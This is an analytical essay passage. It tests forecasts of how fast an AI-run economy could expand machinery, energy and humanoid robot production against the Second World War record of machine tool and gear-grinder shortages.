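An industrial expansion run by advanced AI would probably begin with shortages of particular machines, as the wartime expansion did. AI could do much of the planning quickly and keep existing machines busy for longer. In the most detailed forecast, a fully automated economy doubles its output of machinery within months, though its energy supply takes about four years to double. But that forecast treats machinery as a single product, whereas a factory in 1941 could have plenty of lathes and be unable to start work because it lacked grinders.

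### What has changed since 1943

In 1943 an operator moved a machine tool's cutter by hand, or cams and stops controlled it. On modern machines, computers control the cutter. Continental Motors used a drill, a turret lathe and a milling machine to make one rocker arm. A modern machining centre mills, drills and bores, and changes its own cutters, so it can do several jobs on a part without anyone moving the part to another machine.

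Computer control has removed much of the need for jigs in the strict sense, because the machine can position a drill without a sleeve to guide it. But factories still need fixtures to hold parts, and dies for their presses. Toolmakers can now save time by printing light fixtures and gauges from plastic or metal, much as wartime firms did by using wooden punches and welded jigs. Printing is less help with large press dies, which have to withstand heavy loads.

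Engineers also design parts and tools on computers. A fixture designer can start from the exact shape of the part and check by simulation whether the cutter will hit a clamp. Computer design would have saved Packard much of the ten months it spent redrawing the Merlin, but manufacturers would still have had to scrap or rework finished dies when designers changed a part.

Lead times for machinery still vary widely. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, gives lead times of weeks for standard machinery and more than a year for some specialised equipment. Binder does not give separate figures for a machining centre, a die or a fixture. His range is similar to that of 1939, when some specialised machine tools took up to two years to build.

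New factories are not obviously quicker to equip now than in the early 1940s. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, note that Tesla's Shanghai car factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. The Detroit Tank Arsenal went from ground preparation to a running pilot tank in seven months. Ford needed eight to ten months to convert an existing plant in Louisville to electric vehicles. These periods may leave out time firms spent waiting for dies and machines ordered beforehand.

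Machine tool builders are also busy again in some countries. American manufacturers ordered 3,471 machines worth $1.007 billion in September 2026, according to American Machinist's *Machine Tool Orders Topped $1B in September* (2026). The value was a record and twice that of a year earlier. The trade association that collects the figures noticed that buyers were choosing simpler machines. It suggested that, if this continued, it might be because builders were short of capacity and could deliver those machines sooner. Orders to Japanese builders were 60 per cent higher than a year before, according to RTTNews' *Japan Machine Tool Orders Surge 60.4% In September* (2026).

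German machine tool builders were using only 73 per cent of their capacity early in the year, according to 3D Printing Industry's *German Machine Tool Orders Rise 15 Percent Amid Cautious Optimism* (2026). In principle they could have raised output by up to 37 per cent without new plant. But they had cut their workforce by nearly 9 per cent in a year and would have had to rehire those workers.

### AI in machining and tool design

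Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had modest results in early machining tests. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) reviews an experiment in which engineers asked two versions of ChatGPT to write machining programs, explain them and correct errors. The newer version, GPT-4, produced more correct cutter paths, but only for simple operations such as drilling, and it relied heavily on guidance from the user.

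Later systems check the program before anyone runs it. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) describes one that compares the cutter's path with paths known to be safe and then corrects itself. The paper proposes adding mathematical proofs of safety, because a program that looks reasonable can still drive a cutter into a clamp.

*MillBill* (2026), by researchers at Lomonosov Moscow State University and other Russian institutions, covers more of a process planner's job. A neural network first identifies the holes, pockets and slots in a digital model of the part. Geometric software then chooses from up to six directions of approach, checking that a cutter can reach the bottom of each feature without the wider holder behind it hitting the part. A language model revises the operations, cutters and speeds in a standard plan. The software works out the exact cutter paths, simulates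 the cut and returns any errors to the language model. The system makes at most three attempts and keeps the best.

The researchers tested MillBill on 100 parts. Its programs left 97.4 per cent of the surface within 0.1 mm of the design, compared with 94.3 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model that had to write its own geometry software. Without its language model, MillBill reached 97.0 per cent. Most of its advantage therefore came from conventional software and a standard plan, which engineers could use without waiting for more advanced AI.

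These scores do not show how many of the parts would have worked. The 2.6 per cent of the surface outside the limit could include a bearing hole, and 0.1 mm is about twice the error that American tank makers allowed in a turret ring. The simulation also calculates only what material the cutter removes, not whether the part bends, warms up or slips in its clamps.

If such programs work on real machines, they should help toolmakers more than production lines. Suppose a part takes eight hours to program and four hours to cut. Automatic programming would reduce the time for a single fixture component from 12 hours to four, but would save only eight hours out of 4,008 on a run of 1,000 identical parts. Dies and fixtures are mostly one-off jobs, so automatic programming could increase what a toolroom produces with the same machines.

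MillBill produces a cutting program for each direction of approach, but someone still has to design a fixture to hold the part. Researchers have automated some of that work. *Numerical shape and topology optimization of regions supporting the boundary conditions* (2025) presents a mathematical method that looks for the arrangement of clamps and locators (the surfaces a part rests against) that deforms the part least. The software in *Fabrica* (2025) designs trays that hold parts ready for robot arms to pick up. Trays are easier to design because they do not have to resist the force of a cutter.

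A test in *OfficeTown* (2026) is closer to a tool designer's whole job. AI agents must propose two different fixtures for a part, with calculations and editable designs. The fixtures must stay within limits on size and height and leave room for inspection. The documents the agents receive do not specify whether a fixture may locate the part by its pin holes. A human designer would probably have to ask the engineer responsible, and faster design work would not shorten the wait for an answer.

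### A tenfold increase with human workers

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI to raise output a great deal before robots replace factory workers. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they describe as rough, they imagine workers wearing cameras and microphones so that an AI system can watch and advise them as they work. The same data would help it replan whole factories. They estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold, over "a few years" according to the note's summary.

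| Source of the gain | Increase | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2-fold | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3-fold | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2-fold | Office workers move to physical jobs |
| Combined | 12-fold, rounded to about 10 | The three gains multiply |

The gains probably overlap, because a top firm may owe part of its lead to better workers. If better workers account for a factor of 1.5 in the threefold gap between firms, the combined gain falls from twelvefold to eightfold. Top firms may also have better machines, which other firms cannot get from advice alone.

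Machines are the main omission. A lathe that runs 40 hours a week can run at most 168 hours, or 4.2 times as long. To produce ten times as much, it would also have to make 2.4 times as many parts an hour. Between 1929 and 1944, American metalworking output grew about 2.8 times as much as the number of machines, but that took 15 years and included gains from better equipment. A tenfold increase would almost certainly need many more machines as well as better direction.

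American machine tool builders came close to a tenfold increase, raising output about seven and a half times between 1939 and 1942. But they could recruit from other industries and send work to firms with spare machines, which industry as a whole cannot do.

The proposal to move office workers into factories could also run into a shortage of people to train them. Warner & Swasey became much less efficient in 1950 when it hired more people than its existing workers could train. AI might avoid much of this problem by coaching each recruit individually. It could also replan many factories at once, whereas wartime Britain never had enough planning engineers. Coaching and planning are the most convincing parts of Davidson and Hadshar's case.

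In the next stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. The world's robot population most recently took six years to double. They think that with today's technology and plenty of AI to direct the work, it might double in about a year. Their main calculation starts from American manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to about half the value of its buildings and equipment. At that rate, it could reproduce them in about two years. They think AI management could shorten this by a factor of two to four, though building factories quickly would raise the cost.

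### An economy that builds its own machines

Binder reaches a similar doubling time by a more detailed method. He uses input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. Making machinery requires steel and electronics, for example, and making steel requires ore, electricity and more machinery. Binder adds the equipment each industry needs and the rate at which it wears out. He then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything. In simplified form:

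x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the output of every industry, Ax is the part that other industries use up, and Dx replaces worn-out equipment. The rest, gBx, is new equipment and buildings, where B is the amount of these that each unit of output requires and g is the growth rate. In an economy with only one industry, $100 of equipment and buildings might produce $90 of goods a year, of which $25 goes on materials and $5 on replacing worn-out equipment. The remaining $60 buys new equipment and buildings, so g is 0.6 a year and the economy doubles in about 14 months (ln 2 ÷ 0.6 = 1.16 years).

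Binder assumes that computers and robots costing $30,000 each replace workers, but that American production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. Robots and computers are a small part of the cost, and making them ten times as expensive raises the doubling time only to about two years. Running machines for longer hours makes a larger difference. The last column accounts for more expensive mining and energy, and for average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings.

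| How long factories run | Doubling time without delays (months) | With delays and costlier resources (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Current hours | 15 | 18 |
| Full use of existing shifts | 12 | 15 |
| Round the clock, with normal stoppages | 11 | 14 |
| Every hour of the week | 7 | 9 |

Delays matter more as growth gets faster, because a new machine that is not yet working could have been making other machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains this with a simple economy in which plant produces new plant worth a share r of its own value each year, and each new piece starts work after a delay of L years. The growth rate then satisfies

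g = r × e^(−gL)

With r at 0.8 and no delay, the economy doubles in ten months. A one-year delay raises the doubling time to 17 months. If better management doubles r to 1.6, the doubling time falls to five months without the delay but only to 11 months with it. Managers would therefore gain more from installing machines quickly as the machines became more productive.

All these figures describe an economy that has already specialised in growth, which today's has not. Machinery's share of American output would have to rise from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent to match Binder's fastest-growing economy, and construction's from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent. Binder (2026) concedes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the machine tools needed to build more robots "are themselves in short supply".

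He models the change from one economy to the other with 71 industries. Machinery starts so small that the rest of the economy can supply it with plenty of steel, electricity and labour, and machinery output doubles within months. Electricity generation is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment, so it takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. Working round the clock would cut that first doubling to about two and a half years, but realistic construction delays bring it back to around four.

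### How the forecast compares with the war

The wartime record supports Binder's general pattern. American machine tool output doubled in 12 to 17 months between 1939 and 1941, while the number of machines installed in metalworking grew by only about 60 per cent in five years. Even in 1942, the builders made only a third as many machines as the country's metalworking firms had owned at the start of 1940. A small capital-goods industry can grow very quickly and still take years to change a whole country's equipment.

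Binder's assumption about working hours is more optimistic than the wartime record. He compares round-the-clock staffing to wartime mobilisation, but the median American airframe plant never got much above half of round-the-clock staffing, and British machine tool builders' second shifts were usually small. Both countries lacked workers for the extra shifts. Robots would remove that obstacle, but until there were enough of them, an AI-run expansion would still need people to work at night.

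A bigger problem is that Binder's model treats machinery as one product. Eight scarce types, including thread grinders and gear shapers, made up only about 7 per cent of American metalworking machines in 1945. In an invented example, builders can make 100 machines a month, of which seven are gear grinders, and new robot factories need 40 gear grinders a month. In the model, the builders can supply them at once, because any machinery can serve any purpose. In practice, they would have to increase their output of gear grinders nearly sixfold. If that output doubled every eight months, this would take about 20 months, and the robot factories would have to wait even if lathes were plentiful.

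Other firms could shorten this wait, as makers of textile machinery did when Britain needed shell machines. Computer-controlled machines are also more versatile than most wartime ones, so a builder can switch them to new parts by changing the program and the fixture. But the shell machines took nearly three years to develop. AI might reduce the design work to weeks, but the firms would still have to build and test the machines.

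In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a commenter put a version of this objection to Binder, arguing that computer chip production might hold up growth because it is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that higher production can make up for long lead times. He also accepted that he might have missed a shortage hidden inside a larger industry. The commenter answered that the answer depends entirely on whether extra spending can expand such a complex industry quickly. The wartime evidence suggests that an industry's small share of total spending is little reason to rule it out as a bottleneck, since thread grinders were a tiny share too.

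Another difference is that Binder's delay estimates for individual industries count the time to make something but leave out the time an order spends waiting. He allows three months for a power transformer, for example, although buyers wait years for one. This makes sense for an economy in steady growth, because an order waiting in a queue ties up no steel or machinery and enough new capacity would end the queue. An expansion in its first year does not have that capacity. At the end of 1940, the average American machine tool order had about a year's work ahead of it in the queue.

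The forecast may also underestimate how fast the economy would grow, because firms would not keep using 2017 methods. Later in the series, Binder estimates that the economy could double every four to eight months if firms changed their methods without inventing anything new. They could do without offices and driver's cabs, manage every factory as well as the best ones, and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.

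The argument for cheaper equipment is the same as for soft dies, since there is little point in building a machine to last 30 years if the economy will need different ones in three. Binder also finds that older American methods would allow faster growth, because they used more labour and less equipment for each ton of product. If robots were cheap, a 1947 steel mill with 50 workers might be better than a modern one with five. His estimate of how much simpler each kind of equipment could become is weaker, because he took it from the AI system Claude and had no measurements to check it against.

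Better design can also get around a shortage, as Chrysler did with its five-engine tank motor. AI could search for such substitutes across every product at once. This would help most where a shortage of one machine was delaying a product that could use a cruder part. It would help less with making grinders and gear cutters, which have to be accurate to be useful.

### Robots and their gearboxes

Denain and Rivière focus on robots and assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. To judge how quickly output could grow if demand jumped, they compare production before and after several wars and other shocks.

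| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| American fighters, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold |

In the most comparable cases, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. If the shock to robot production comes at the end of 2027, the same multipliers give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. When Denain and Rivière look at factories and components instead, they find 5 to 10 million plausible and 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable. The lower figures are more convincing, because fighter and tank production grew partly through factories whose machines and jigs were already on order. A robot maker starting in 2028 would spend much of that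 year building and equipping its factory.

The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a simple humanoid needs six, so existing output could supply at most 500,000 robots a year. Each robot also needs four reducers of another type, and annual output of 2 million gives the same limit. Robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more.

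A shortage of robot reducers would look very much like the wartime shortages, because a reducer factory needs machines that cut and finish gears accurately, as engine and tank factories did. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand soared. American machine tool builders increased their output 7.5-fold in three years, so the lower end is believable, but the upper end would be four times as large an increase. Robots with simpler grippers would need fewer reducers, and better software has already let robots do some precise work with such grippers.

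Forecasts that put superintelligent AI in charge are much higher and have much less evidence behind them. In the discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, one commenter guessed that a human-run effort on a wartime scale could increase robot production tenfold every year for about five years. He thought that with superintelligent AI directing everything, the world might make a billion robots a year within about a year. Even his human-run case is far faster than the growth of American aircraft production, which rose about 24-fold between 1938 and 1944, or 1.7-fold a year on average.

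Another commenter pointed out that a humanoid robot has more parts for its size than a car and would need more machine time. Car company executives said much the same about aircraft in 1940. Car factories could still contribute floor space, suppliers and production engineers to building humanoids, as they did for aircraft.

### Orders, demand and the last human tasks

Machine tool builders will not invest in an expansion unless they believe in it. Binder expects investors to invest heavily in machinery once AI can do human work. But American builders resisted expanding in 1940 even with full order books, and German builders who have just cut their workforce after three years of falling orders might be equally cautious. AI could forecast demand better, but a builder would still want a customer or a government to share the risk, as the US government did through pool orders.

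Demand for humanoid robots is weak now because they cannot do much. Melonee Wise, a former product chief at the robot maker Agility Robotics, considers demand a bigger problem than manufacturing, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra leans towards the view that robots' bodies are good enough but their brains are not. If she is right, an advance in AI could suddenly make existing robot designs useful. Orders would then arrive long before anyone had built the gear-cutting capacity to meet them.

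A forum post introducing Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objects that Binder has shown explosive growth to be possible but has said little about how likely it is. This is a fair description of the input-output model, which assumes full automation from the start. Binder argues separately that countries would find it hard to hold back, because any that allowed robot factories would soon become much richer than its rivals. That is a reason to expect governments to try, but it leaves open how they would get the first gear grinders.

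Some jobs might also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the economy could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone whose job had disappeared could do the remaining task. This works for tasks that people can learn quickly, but if the remaining task were fitting the slides of precision machine tools by hand, most of those people would need long training first.
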